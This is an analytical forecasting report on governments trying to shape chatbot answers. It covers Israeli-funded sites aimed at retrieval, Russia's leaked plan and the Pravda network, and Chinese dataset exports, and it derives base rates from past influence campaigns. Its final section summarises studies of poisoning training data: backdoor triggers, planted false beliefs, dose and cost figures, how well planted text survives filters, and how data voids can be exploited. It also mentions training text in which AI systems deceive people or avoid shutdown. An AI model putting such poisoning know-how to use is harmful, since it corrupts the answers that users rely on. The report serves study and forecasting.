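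404 Media also found an llms.txt file on the site, a plain-text guide that helps language models find and read a site's pages. Jeremy Howard, the Australian AI researcher who proposed the format in 2024, meant it mainly for models that consult a site while answering a question, so the file suggests that the site was aimed at retrieval. The file is weak evidence on its own because many ordinary companies have added one, but Piro's main business makes it stronger evidence. The company sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", in which it maps the forums, reviews and video transcripts that models read and scores each by its effect on their answers. This is generative engine optimisation, the commercial practice of writing web content so that chatbots cite or repeat it.

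Piro's paperwork is less explicit than Clock Tower X's. An invoice dated 30 April, for $900,000, covers audience research, scriptwriting, production, distribution planning and evaluation for content on digital and social platforms. A second, dated 20 June, adds $100,000 for two months of work. Neither description, as 404 Media reports them, mentions chatbots, and the registration gives the purpose as educating the American public. The intention to influence models is therefore inferred from the site's form and the contractor's line of business. The inference is strong, because 124 long, anonymous reports in nine days would be of little use on a site built only for human readers.

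The cost is also uncertain. The Jerusalem Post counts $1 million in work orders for Piro's whole arrangement, while *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (Midlane, 2026) describes a $100,000 campaign. The wording of the larger invoice suggests it covered video production, so Midlane's figure may be closer to what the reports cost. If so, each report cost about $800.

Calcalist, too, describes Hanover's approach as retrieval. Reporters have obtained mixed results when they checked whether chatbots cite Hanover.

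A third set of pages appeared in September 2026. Thakker (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that Israel was paying for IsraelFact.com as part of a $1 million effort. The site had published at least 119 articles in a month, again with questions as headlines, and it states openly that Israel pays for it. Piro's total is also $1 million, so this may be the same budget, and forecasters shouldn't add the two together without checking the filings. Israel began in 2025 with a line in a broad media contract, and within a year it was funding sites whose format makes little sense without chatbots.

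### Russia's leaked plan

The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a Moscow company under American and European sanctions for its part in Doppelgänger, an operation that imitated the websites of Western newspapers. Its leaked planning document, *Projects 2026*, lists "knowledge bases" of more than 200,000 pages for Germany and 50,000 for Armenia. It also lists a monthly target of "training" six AI platforms on edited articles 500 times.

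These are all the agency's own figures, and nobody has verified them. If they are accurate, the Armenian project is the more ambitious of the two. Its 50,000 pages would equal about a sixth of Armenian Wikipedia, the largest reference work in the language, which has only about 300,000 articles. The German project would equal about 7% of German Wikipedia, which has about 3 million. A reference site the size of the Armenian one could rank well in searches on topics that little else in Armenian covers.

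A monthly quota suits chatbot sessions or attempts to win citations better than pretraining. Pasting articles into a chatbot affects only that conversation unless the developer later uses it to improve its models, as some companies do with consumers' conversations when users haven't opted out. Even then, 500 sessions a month, or about 83 per platform if the target covers all six, would be a tiny fraction of the billions of messages that chatbots receive every day.

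The agency may instead mean querying a chatbot repeatedly to test whether it now cites the agency's articles, as marketers do. If the agency hopes to get its articles into a training corpus, the knowledge bases could help, but the quota could not, because showing a page to a chatbot doesn't make the page enter a corpus more often.

The timing of Armenia's parliamentary election, due in June 2026, is another reason to doubt that the agency meant pretraining. If the project was meant to affect that election, there was too little time for a model to be trained on the new pages and reach voters.

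Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, argued from an earlier SDA leak in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024) that the agency inflated its achievements to the people paying it. Such exaggeration weakens the page counts much more than the evidence of intent, because a contractor that exaggerates will exaggerate what its client wants to buy. The plan shows that by 2026 a firm dependent on the Kremlin's money thought influence over AI platforms was worth proposing. It is unknown whether anyone approved or paid for this part of the plan.

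### The Pravda network and the dispute over its purpose

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the Pravda network in February 2024 in a report titled *Portal Kombat*. The report identified 193 websites that almost exclusively republished posts from Russian officials, news agencies and pro-Kremlin social media accounts. The older sites were aimed at readers in Russia and Ukraine, and new ones for Western audiences appeared in 2023. Viginum traced the network to TigerWeb, a web company in Crimea. This technical attribution doesn't establish that a Russian state body ordered or paid for the work.

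Viginum treated the network as propaganda for people, spread through automated publishing and search engine optimisation. A year later, the American Sunlight Project, a Washington nonprofit that studies disinformation, argued in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that the network's likely audience was machines, and called the practice LLM grooming. It reasoned that human visitors had little reason to stay on the sites, which had no search function, a poor layout and scrolling that worked badly. It also estimated that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year.

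Many later accounts treat that argument as fact. Neto writes in a Portuguese daily, in *Desinformação russa chega à inteligência artificial*, that the network's objective is to deceive platforms such as ChatGPT. Sadeghi (2025) describes chatbots absorbing and amplifying falsehoods seeded by Russia, China and Iran in *AI and Data Voids*. But such effects don't establish what the people who planted the stories intended.

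There is some direct evidence that Russian propagandists were thinking about language models. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow who has run fake news sites, told a meeting there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His sites are separate from TigerWeb's operation, so his remark shows that the idea was in circulation, but not whether TigerWeb acted on it.

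The network's owners could have built much the same network for several other reasons. They may want search traffic, since publishing many pages on local subjects in dozens of languages is a common way to catch rare queries. Viginum documented the network's search optimisation before anyone proposed the AI explanation. The owners may also want to be cited. In 2025, DFRLab and the Finnish firm CheckFirst found nearly 2,000 links to the network on Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Such links make Russian claims look better sourced to human readers, but they also carry those claims into text that developers value highly for training.

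The most mundane explanation is that a contractor paid by volume would publish as much as possible at the lowest cost, and wouldn't spend money on a search box.

The network's oldest sites existed years before the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which is evidence against the idea that it was originally built to target language models. Its owners could have changed their aims later, and the expansion into Western languages began in 2023, when chatbots were already famous. But Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the European Union's bans on Russian state broadcasters also gave them reasons to expand.

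The design of the sites is weak evidence that the network was built for language models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network built for models would have huge output, few readers and a poor layout 80% of the time, while one built for search traffic or to please a funder would have them 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 80/60, or 1.33, so a forecaster who started at 30% for the AI explanation would move only to 36%. The pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl don't help distinguish the explanations either. An internal message or a budget that mentioned models would be much stronger evidence than another million articles.

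### China's dataset exports

In August 2026 Pierson and Wang reported in the *New York Times* that Beijing wants Chinese datasets to be used to train models around the world. China's main official texts on training data focus on economic growth. The National Data Administration's three-year plan for "data elements", published in January 2024, calls for high-quality corpora to support large models as part of a programme to raise output in industries from manufacturing to agriculture. The State Council's *AI Plus* guidelines of August 2025 also call for better datasets, to spread AI through the Chinese economy.

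The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China released in Shanghai in July 2025, proposes that countries build high-quality datasets together, explore platforms for sharing data, and make corpora more diverse in order to reduce bias and discrimination. "Diverse" could mean including more text that Beijing approves of, or it could reflect the complaint, also made by Estonia and Taiwan, that models trained mostly on English text serve other cultures poorly. None of these three documents lists changing what foreign models answer about China's politics as an aim.

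China's *Interim Measures* on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". The Shanghai AI Laboratory trained its own model, InternLM, on WanJuan, the same collection it offers to foreigners. Foreign developers who train on WanJuan therefore inherit any omissions made for the domestic market, even if nobody planned to influence their models.

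Giving the data away is also consistent with a commercial motive. Companies and laboratories release datasets and models for free to attract developers, and China's leading AI firms have won many foreign users this way with their models. Analysts who suspect a political motive can point to the Communist Party's old ambition for "discourse power", a greater say in how the world talks about China, and some officials quite likely see datasets as a way to achieve it. But that ambition applies to all of China's media and diplomacy, so it does little to explain why the state promotes this particular export.

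The national plan that Pierson and Wang describe is stronger evidence of deliberate supply of training data than anything in the Russian record. The available texts suggest that the plan's aims are commercial and diplomatic. Political influence may also be a motive, but nobody has publicly put that in writing.

### Grading the cases

| Case | Best evidence | Aim of changing political answers | Training or retrieval |
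|---|---|---|---|
| Clock Tower X | Contract, and Parscale's confirmation | Documented | Retrieval, with training as a possible side effect |
| Hanover Institute | Invoices, site design and Piro's commercial service | Strongly inferred | Retrieval |
| *Projects 2026* | Leaked plan | Documented as a proposal; approval and payment unknown | Unclear, but probably chatbot sessions and retrieval |
| Pravda network | Site design and volume of output | Plausible but unproven, as is state direction | Could serve both |
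| China's datasets | Official plans and the datasets themselves | Unstated | Training |

No public document yet establishes that governments target training data for political ends, though a forecaster could wrongly infer this by combining the cases of Israel and China. Israel has paid to influence models' answers, but the people doing the work describe targeting retrieval, the text models look up when answering. China is deliberately supplying text for models to learn from, but its published reasons are economic and cultural.

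An Israeli contractor could release its reports as a dataset at almost no extra cost, and a Chinese ministry could easily add a sentence about territorial claims to its next data plan. Either would settle question 2 if the document named both the training data and the political purpose.

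## Base rates from earlier information operations

A base rate depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the new one. Widening the class adds cases but makes them less similar to operations that target chatbots, and a narrow class often has too few cases to estimate a rate. Question 3 depends on how many states will appear in the public record, so the most useful history dates each state by when the public first learned of its involvement.

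Organised manipulation of social media is the best-documented example of states adopting a new channel. Foreign online influence campaigns are closer in purpose to Israel's contract, which targets Americans. Attempts to shape search results and Wikipedia are the closest in method, but nobody seems to have counted them systematically.

### Organised social media manipulation

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted the countries with "cyber troops", their term for government, military or party teams that try to manipulate public opinion over social media. *Troops, Trolls and Troublemakers* (Bradshaw and Howard, 2017) listed 28 countries, and *Challenging Truth and Trust* (Bradshaw and Howard, 2018) listed 48. The *2019 Global Inventory of Organised Social Media Manipulation* (Bradshaw and Howard, 2019) listed 70, and *Industrialized Disinformation* (Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard,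 2021) listed 81 for 2020.

For the first inventory, Bradshaw and Howard searched English-language news for words such as "troll" and "sock puppet" and kept 83 of the 104 articles they found. They added reports from think tanks and governments, then checked the results with experts on each country. They left out countries where they saw suspicious activity but no organisation behind it.

Their definition is much broader than a forecaster needs. It covers parties in competitive democracies, and even work that few people would call manipulation. The Czech Republic, for example, is on the 2017 list because of a government unit of about 20 people that posts fact-checks. In 2020, Bradshaw and colleagues found government agencies at work in 62 of the 81 countries, but that count included state-funded media for the first time.

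The 2017 inventory gives the year of the earliest report for each of 28 countries. The first were Brazil and Taiwan in 2010, and the total reached 6 in 2011, 9 in 2012 and 18 in 2013, so the tenth country appeared about three years after the first. But for Brazil and Taiwan the inventory lists parties and no government body. Among the 19 countries where it does list a government body, the first reports date from 2011 (China, Syria and the United States) and the tenth from 2013. These dates may slightly overstate how quickly the practice spread among governments, because a country's earliest report may have been about a party or a volunteer group.

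Platform takedown reports are a separate source. Since 2017 Meta has published the networks it removes for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", in which accounts work together under false identities. *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) counted more than 200 networks from 68 countries. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) put the total at 81 countries by September 2026, with 53 networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China. The match with Oxford's count of 81 is a coincidence.

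Meta's staff can see technical evidence that reporters cannot, but only on Meta's own services. They record the country a network operates from, which may not be the country that pays for it. One network in the 2026 report worked from France and Spain, probably through freelancers hired on behalf of Russian individuals. The totals include political parties and commercial firms as well as states, and only about a third of the networks up to 2022 aimed solely at foreign audiences. The figure of 81 is therefore far too high as a count of governments that might buy influence over foreigners' chatbots.

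### Foreign influence campaigns

The strictest dataset comes from a Princeton team's paper, *Trends in Online Influence Efforts* (Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt, 2020). It defines a foreign influence effort as a coordinated campaign by one state to affect politics in another, through content designed to look as if it came from the target country. The team read more than 920 media reports, required at least three sources for each case, and had all three authors review every candidate. They found 76 foreign efforts that began between 2013 and 2019, 64% of them Russian.

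Martin and colleagues name only seven responsible states: Russia, China, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Venezuela, although they count six elsewhere in the same paper. Four of the seven had started campaigns by the end of 2013. Fewer than ten states had done so by the end of 2019, at least six years after the first, although the team could not determine who was behind a few of the campaigns.

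A later, peer-reviewed edition, *Introducing the Online Political Influence Efforts dataset* (2023), extends the record to early 2021 and contains 78 foreign efforts, only two more than before.

The same team also recorded 20 domestic efforts, run by 18 countries, in which a government or ruling party posed as ordinary citizens at home. The first began in 2011 and the tenth country joined in 2017, so it took six years to reach ten countries under the Princeton rules, compared with two or three in the Oxford inventory. Both teams studied much the same activity in the same decade, and much of the difference comes from how much proof each required.

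The Princeton criteria would probably exclude Clock Tower X, the first case in the chatbot record. Martin and colleagues leave out propaganda that does not hide its origin, and Clock Tower X names its client on its websites. Their rate therefore covers only covert operations. Open operations may spread faster, because a government has less to fear from exposure, and they are easier to count.

### Search results and Wikipedia

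For a government, changing what chatbots retrieve is much the same task as moving a page up Google's results or rewriting an encyclopedia entry. Such attempts are poorly documented. Martin and colleagues list Google among the platforms in 13% of the foreign efforts (about ten) and Wikipedia in 1% (one case), but they don't say how many of the ten involved search rankings. They also warn that Facebook and Twitter are prominent in their data partly because those companies published so much about state operations.

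*Winning the Web* (Brandt, Schafer et al., 2022), the best-known study of Chinese state media in search results, tracked daily results for 12 terms about Xinjiang and Covid-19 on Google, Bing and YouTube over 120 days. In news searches for "Xinjiang", at least one Chinese state outlet appeared in the top ten results 88% of the time. State media can achieve this outcome just by publishing constantly on a subject that few other outlets cover every day, so it does not show that anyone set out to manipulate the rankings.

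Firms were offering governments this kind of service 14 years before Clock Tower X's contract. In 2011 reporters from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism posed as agents for Uzbekistan and recorded executives of the London public relations firm Bell Pottinger explaining how they could push critical coverage down Google's results and deal with unfavourable Wikipedia entries. The client was invented, so the case adds no state to the count. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, banned seven users in mainland China over fears of infiltration, but did not publicly blame the Chinese state.

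These cases are too scattered to show how long it takes for ten states to adopt a tactic. They are still a useful warning, because states may have tried to influence search results and Wikipedia for well over a decade without leaving a record that a forecaster could count. If attempts to influence chatbots follow the same pattern, the number of publicly known cases will stay low regardless of what governments do.

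### How long exposure takes, and who does the work

The Princeton data suggest that campaigns can stay hidden for years. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates each began a campaign about Libya in 2013, but Martin and colleagues could identify these only after Facebook removed the accounts in August 2019.

Comparing two editions of the dataset shows how common late discovery is. *Trends in Online Foreign Influence Efforts* (Martin and Shapiro, July 2019) reported 53 foreign efforts that began between 2013 and 2018. The edition published thirteen months later reported 73 for the same years. The first edition had missed 20 of the 73, or 27%, even though the 73 efforts had begun, on average, about three years before it was published. At least 12 of the 20 were identified from information that came out after the first edition was finished. The real share of missing efforts must be higher,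 because some remain undiscovered.

Foreign efforts lasted 2.7 years on average, with a median of two. These figures would roughly measure the delay between start and exposure if exposure usually ended a campaign, but it often doesn't. Meta first reported the Russian operation Doppelgänger in 2022, and its operators were still trying to run advertisements in 2026. Defenders who already know an operator can detect new activity much faster. Doppelgänger's new advertisements about Hungary started in March 2026, and Meta caught them before the Hungarian election that spring.

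A reasonable estimate is that a covert campaign takes two to three years to become public, though some take six or more. Where a disclosure law applies, it can take only days, as it did for Clock Tower X.

Contractors have run a large share of past campaigns. In the Princeton data, companies took part in 45% of foreign efforts and 35% to 40% of domestic ones. Nobody could identify the organisation responsible for about a quarter of the foreign efforts, and excluding those raises the companies' share to about 61%. These companies probably include the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company whose only documented customer was the Russian government, so states bought a smaller share of the work on the open market.

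The Oxford researchers, who counted countries rather than campaigns, found private firms at work in 9 of 28 countries (32%) in 2017 and 48 of 81 (59%) in 2020. Brookings' *How disinformation evolved in 2020*, which examined 147 operations that Facebook and Twitter had removed since 2018, also describes growing use of marketing and public relations firms.

Contractors affect how fast a method spreads because they carry it from one client to the next. *Political Influence Through Social Media Is Growing, But Slowly* (Shapiro, Martin and Ilhardt, 2020) describes Smaat, a Saudi marketing firm that worked for Coca-Cola, Toyota and the Saudi government, and mixed political messages into its commercial posts. Nimmo and Agranovich describe a network in Mexico that supported two rivals for the same elected post. Contractors also carried out both Israeli chatbot projects and drew up the Russian plan.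 A firm that has built a method for one government has a strong incentive to offer it to others.

Hiring a firm also hides the client. When Facebook exposed Archimedes Group, an Israeli company that had interfered in politics across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, researchers could not find out who had paid it. Spending records are sparse for the same reason. Bradshaw and colleagues traced almost $60 million in government and party contracts with such firms since 2009, but suspected that the true total was much higher. Press reports put Clock Tower X's contract alone at $46.5 million.

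### A growth curve for chatbot influence

The dated reports in the 2017 Oxford inventory cover the early years of social media manipulation, which makes them a better match for chatbot work today than the later totals. For the 19 countries with a government body, the running count was 3 in 2011, then 6, 12, 14, 16, 17 and finally 19 in 2017. A straight line describes these numbers tolerably well:

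N = 1 + r × t

The best-fitting line through the seven counts rises by 2.6 states a year. In September 2025, when Israel's contract became public, one state was publicly known to have tried to influence chatbots. If that number grows by 2.6 a year, it would reach about 7 by the end of 2027 (1 + 2.6 × 2.3 years) and about 15 by the end of 2030 (1 + 2.6 × 5.3 years).

Foreign influence campaigns spread the most slowly of the classes with a usable count. Seven states adopted them in the seven years from 2013 to 2019, so r is 1 new state per year.

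| Past activity | New states a year | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media manipulation, including parties | 3.8 | 10 | 21 |
| Social media manipulation, government bodies | 2.6 | 7 | 15 |
| Foreign influence campaigns | 1.0 | 3 | 6 |

The row that includes political parties shows how much a loose definition can raise the figure. It should carry little weight because a party in a competitive democracy does not count as a government in question 3.

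Diffusion often follows an S-shaped curve, with slow growth at first and faster growth later, so a straight line may be the wrong shape. Constant percentage growth is a simple alternative for the early part of the curve. The Oxford totals grew by about 42% a year between 2017 and 2020. At that rate, a count of one state would reach two by the end of 2027 and six or seven by the end of 2030, close to the foreign campaigns row. The choice of curve can therefore affect the forecast as much as the choice of reference class.

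Fifteen months of data are already available to check the predictions. The line for government bodies predicts about four states by early December 2026, and the line for foreign campaigns predicts about two. The public record contains two states, Israel and Russia.

If new states come to light independently and at a steady average rate, the chance of exactly one new state in 15 months is about 12% at 2.6 a year and 36% at 1.0 a year. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3 in favour of the slower rate. A forecaster who began by giving the two rates equal odds would now put about 75% on the slower one. This is only a moderate shift, and undiscovered programmes could account for some of it.

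Restarting both lines from two states in December 2026 gives a narrower range:

| Past activity | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media manipulation, government bodies | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| Foreign influence campaigns | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Weighting the slower line at 75% gives between three and four states by the end of 2027 and about eight by the end of 2030. These are central estimates, and the rates are so uncertain that the actual counts could easily be higher or lower.

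They are also counts of states that try to change chatbots' answers by any route. No such curve exists yet for states targeting training data, because no case has been documented.

### Whether the curve measures adoption

Some of the growth in past counts came from better searching. Bradshaw and Howard could read only English-language sources in 2017. By 2020 the Oxford team worked in eight languages and had help from BBC Monitoring, a service that follows foreign media, on eight more countries: Ghana, Eritrea, Iraq, Kuwait, Libya, Oman, Rwanda and Yemen. All eight are on the 2020 list but not the 2017 list. The wider search accounts for these 8 of the 53 additions, although some of those governments may really have started between 2017 and 2020. This is a good reason to fit the curve to the dated reports from 2010 to 2017 rather than to the jump from 28 countries to 81.

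Late discovery makes counts for the most recent years too low. In September 2020, Shapiro and colleagues called the trend positive because only Russia had begun new foreign efforts in 2019, and it had begun only three. But their earlier edition had just turned out to have missed 20 cases, so a low count for the final year was weak evidence. The later edition suggests that they were at least partly right, since another review added very little to the count. But Meta's count of Russian networks rose from 34 in 2022 to 53 in 2026, so Russia had clearly not stopped.

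Detection is probably improving faster for chatbots than it did for social media. The first global inventory of social media manipulation was published seven years after the first reports of it, whereas reporters were searching FARA filings for chatbot contracts within weeks of the first one. If the public count rises faster during 2027 but most of the newly exposed programmes began in 2025, then governments started earlier than the curve assumes, and adoption has not necessarily sped up.

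The main reason to expect faster spread this time is that generating text now takes much less labor. In 2017 a government that wanted a large volume of content needed staff, and the Oxford inventory lists teams ranging from fewer than 20 people to China's two million. Now a contractor can fill a website with long reports in days. Meta found some use of generative AI in every network it described in the second half of 2026, which it considers a marked change from a year earlier.

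The number of countries where information operations originate has not surged as text has become cheaper to produce. Meta's count rose from 68 in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 81 in September 2026. That is about 3.5 new countries a year, compared with about 13 a year over the previous five years. Some slowdown was unavoidable because the most active countries were already on the list. But if the cost of writing had held the others back, more of them should have appeared by now. Shapiro and colleagues noted in 2020 that many countries could run foreign campaigns but chose not to, which suggests that fear of retaliation or doubts about the benefit mattered more than cost.

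AI seems to have changed existing operations more than it has created new ones. Influence networks began to adopt AI-generated profile photos in 2019, and more than two-thirds of the networks Meta removed in 2022 probably used them. If chatbot work spreads the same way among governments that already pay for online influence, the straight-line projections underestimate its growth. Oxford's 2020 inventory found 62 countries where government agencies were already active, and if even a third of them added chatbots to their campaigns by 2030, the total would be about 20.

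The comparison with photographs has limits. A fake face costs almost nothing and improves a campaign already running, whereas influencing a chatbot requires websites, search optimisation and repeated testing, with little feedback on whether any of it works. The upper end of the range should therefore have more room than the lower end, but the two states known after 15 months do not yet suggest rapid spread.

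## What it takes to change a model through its training text

Researchers have used training text to change language models in three ways, which news reports often confuse. A backdoor is a hidden response that appears only when a user types a trigger phrase. A false answer to a narrow question, such as which of two vaccines has fewer side effects, can reach anyone who asks it. A general shift in opinion affects answers to many questions, including some that the added text never mentioned. Backdoors take the least text, but they are of little use for propaganda. A foreign ministry would want favourable answers about its own disputes, and text written to produce them has to compete with the rest of the corpus and have an effect that survives post-training.

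### The 250-document study

The best-known result comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Half were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the others, all from the two smallest sizes, were trained on either 10 or 40. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus. Every poisoned document opened with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a made-up trigger word and several hundred random tokens.

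Models trained on 250 of these documents wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The team measured the effect by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes more random. An increase of 50 means visibly damaged text, and 250 documents produced an increase of more than 200 at every model size. A hundred documents were not enough. The same 250 documents worked even on the largest models, which were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' corpus (about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion). Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models much harder to poison.

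Changing political beliefs is different from planting a trigger word. The trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no other text contradicts the 250 documents, whereas a claim about who owns a disputed island competes with the encyclopedia entries, news reports and forum arguments on the subject. Ordinary users would also never type the trigger, and the gibberish it produces wouldn't persuade them if they did.

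Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a second trigger, which made a model switch from English to German. When announcing the study, Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, and that attackers' main difficulty is getting their text into a corpus. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) derives scaling rules that depend on the regime, so a number that stays constant in one setting may change in another.

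Press accounts left out most of these limits. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* said that 250 files can make advanced models "collapse instantly", but the poisoned models worked normally until they were given the trigger, and none was close to the most advanced of its time. A PC Gamer headline extended the result to models of any size, though the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. DFRLab cited the study as evidence that 250 documents can compromise the answers of "very large" models, but the model in DFRLab's own memorisation tests has 405 billion parameters, 31 times as many as the largest in the experiment.

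### False answers on narrow questions

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data last through post-training. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. One of their four attacks targeted the models' beliefs, using invented conversations that always favoured one product over another or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as whether Texas is larger than California. After post-training, the models still leaned towards the planted answers. A backdoor meant to switch off safety training did not survive.

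Zhang and colleagues also found that a much smaller dose, 0.001% of the corpus, could have a lasting effect. But they tested that dose only with a gibberish trigger, so the figure does not apply to beliefs.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, researchers replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. Harmful completions rose by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. In a training run of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, or fewer than 2,000 articles of the length the researchers used. They had a chatbot write 50,000 such articles for less than $100, so 2,000 would cost about $4. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, so a developer might not notice the change.

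A 4.8% rise is weak support for the claim in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* that such a dose makes "the entire training set" likely to spread errors. The models were also small, at 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the researchers tested them as plain text completers, on phrases about a drug's risks or side effects. The study is good evidence that a model absorbs false claims from a small amount of text, but much weaker evidence about what a finished chatbot would tell a patient.

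Larger models can absorb a false fact quite deeply. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Meta model on 40,000 machine-written documents for each false fact. They then gave it tasks where the fact mattered indirectly, warned it that it had learned something false, and had a second model argue with it. Plausible falsehoods, such as a golfer's supposed refusal to join a rival league, mostly held up. Falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity, were brittle. Most political claims are more like the plausible falsehoods, because little else a model has learned would show, for example, who fired first in a border clash.

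However, Slocum and colleagues had advantages that an outside publisher lacks. They trained the model on their documents after post-training, with no later training to correct them, and these made up half of the documents in that round. Less text can be enough on a political subject, since Waight and colleagues shifted a small model's answers with 6,400 state-scripted articles.

### A general tilt in opinion

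The closest controlled experiment on a general tilt concerns how AI systems behave rather than politics. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens. They added roughly 1% of synthetic text to the training data of some models, in which AI systems deceive people, seek power or avoid being shut down. Other models got the same amount of text in which AI systems behave well. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios.

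Without added text, the model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding stories of bad behaviour raised this only to 51% and had no effect on questions about situations the stories did not cover. Adding stories of good behaviour cut it to 9%, and the improvement carried over to new situations. After post-training, the model with the good stories still behaved much better than the unmodified one, and the model with the bad stories also behaved better than the unmodified one. Other ways of adding the bad stories caused harm that lasted through post-training, so post-training does not reliably remove such harm. But it seems to preserve a change in behaviour more easily when the developer wants that change.

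The added 1% was about 5.5 billion tokens. The Hanover Institute's 560,000 words are roughly 750,000 tokens, so Israel's contractor would have to publish about 7,000 times as much to match it, even if every page were included in the training corpus.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined political opinion in corpora that developers had already used. On average, 5.4% of documents in the pretraining corpora leaned left or right. Across eight policy issues, the stance of the training data correlated with the stance of the resulting models at 0.88, and the link persisted after post-training. The correlation is strong, but it covers only eight issues, and the study did not vary the data to test whether the models' stances would change.

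In a sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data, 3.84% of documents leaned left and 2.17% leaned right. If those shares hold across the 3.15 billion web documents in the final mix, it contains about 53 million more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. To even them out by adding text, about that many new right-leaning documents would have to survive the filters. No known government programme is close to this scale. But governments have little reason to attempt it, because they usually want better answers about their own war, border or leader, and those subjects take up much less of the corpus.

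### Filters, competing text and post-training

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting comments on other people's web pages and tracked them through the filters behind Olmo 3's corpus. Only 3.4% of the pages in their Common Crawl sample had comments. The software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and filters for form, language and quality then passed 5.5% of the pages where the comments remained. Multiplying these rates shows that a planted comment would get through on 0.13% of all pages.

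Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's documents, which is 0.067%. But a propagandist would reach 0.13% only by commenting on every page in the archive that allows comments. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues considered 0.1% of a corpus within an attacker's reach, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of an earlier Olmo corpus and an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy. With Wikipedia's smaller share in Olmo 3, the same method would affect about 0.004% of the documents, well below 0.1%.

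The filters assess a page's form and cannot check whether its claims are true. Pages with planted comments passed them at a rate of 5.5%, slightly below the 7.2% for pages with their original comments. Deduplication removed none of the planted text in this test, although it would remove much more from a network of copied posts like Pravda. For medicine, researchers have built a stronger check that compares a model's statements with a database of accepted medical relationships, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful ones. The same method would not work for claims about who is to blame for a war, because no comparable database could settle that question.

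Competing text is probably a bigger obstacle than filtering. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, gave small Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, extra training on text about 52 well-established facts, and varied how much of it was false:

| False share of the text | Questions on which models preferred the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
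| 90% or more | over 55% |

The paper's abstract gives the 55% figure for every share from 50% upwards, but the detailed results do not support this. The extra training text contained only these facts, so the experiment does not account for how a real corpus would dilute them. Even so, it suggests that the outcome on a contested fact depends heavily on how much of the text about that fact is false.

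This makes data voids, topics with little existing text, easier to target. If 300 documents in a hypothetical corpus discussed a minor border incident accurately, adding 300 with a false version would bring the false share to 50%. Adding 300 false documents about the war in Gaza would make almost no difference because so many others discuss it. Churina and colleagues also found that false beliefs carried over only partly from one language to another, so a campaign in English may have little effect on answers in Arabic.

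In Graf and colleagues' second experiment, post-training removed most of the bias that planted text had created. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In the largest model, planted text amounting to 0.001% of the corpus, about 520,000 tokens, raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 63.7%. After a first stage of post-training, only 2.3 percentage points of the increase remained. With a hundred times as much planted text, 2.6 points remained. Smaller models retained more of the bias, so post-training seems to remove it more effectively as models get larger.

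Zhang and colleagues had found that planted beliefs survive post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The dose does not explain why the two studies disagree, because Graf and colleagues used up to about 52 million tokens on a single comparison, while Zhang and colleagues spread 100 million over dozens. The post-training is a likelier reason, since the 2026 experiment used Olmo 3's newer and larger set of example conversations. The 2026 result therefore deserves more weight in forecasts about current chatbots, although 1.3 billion parameters is tiny by commercial standards.

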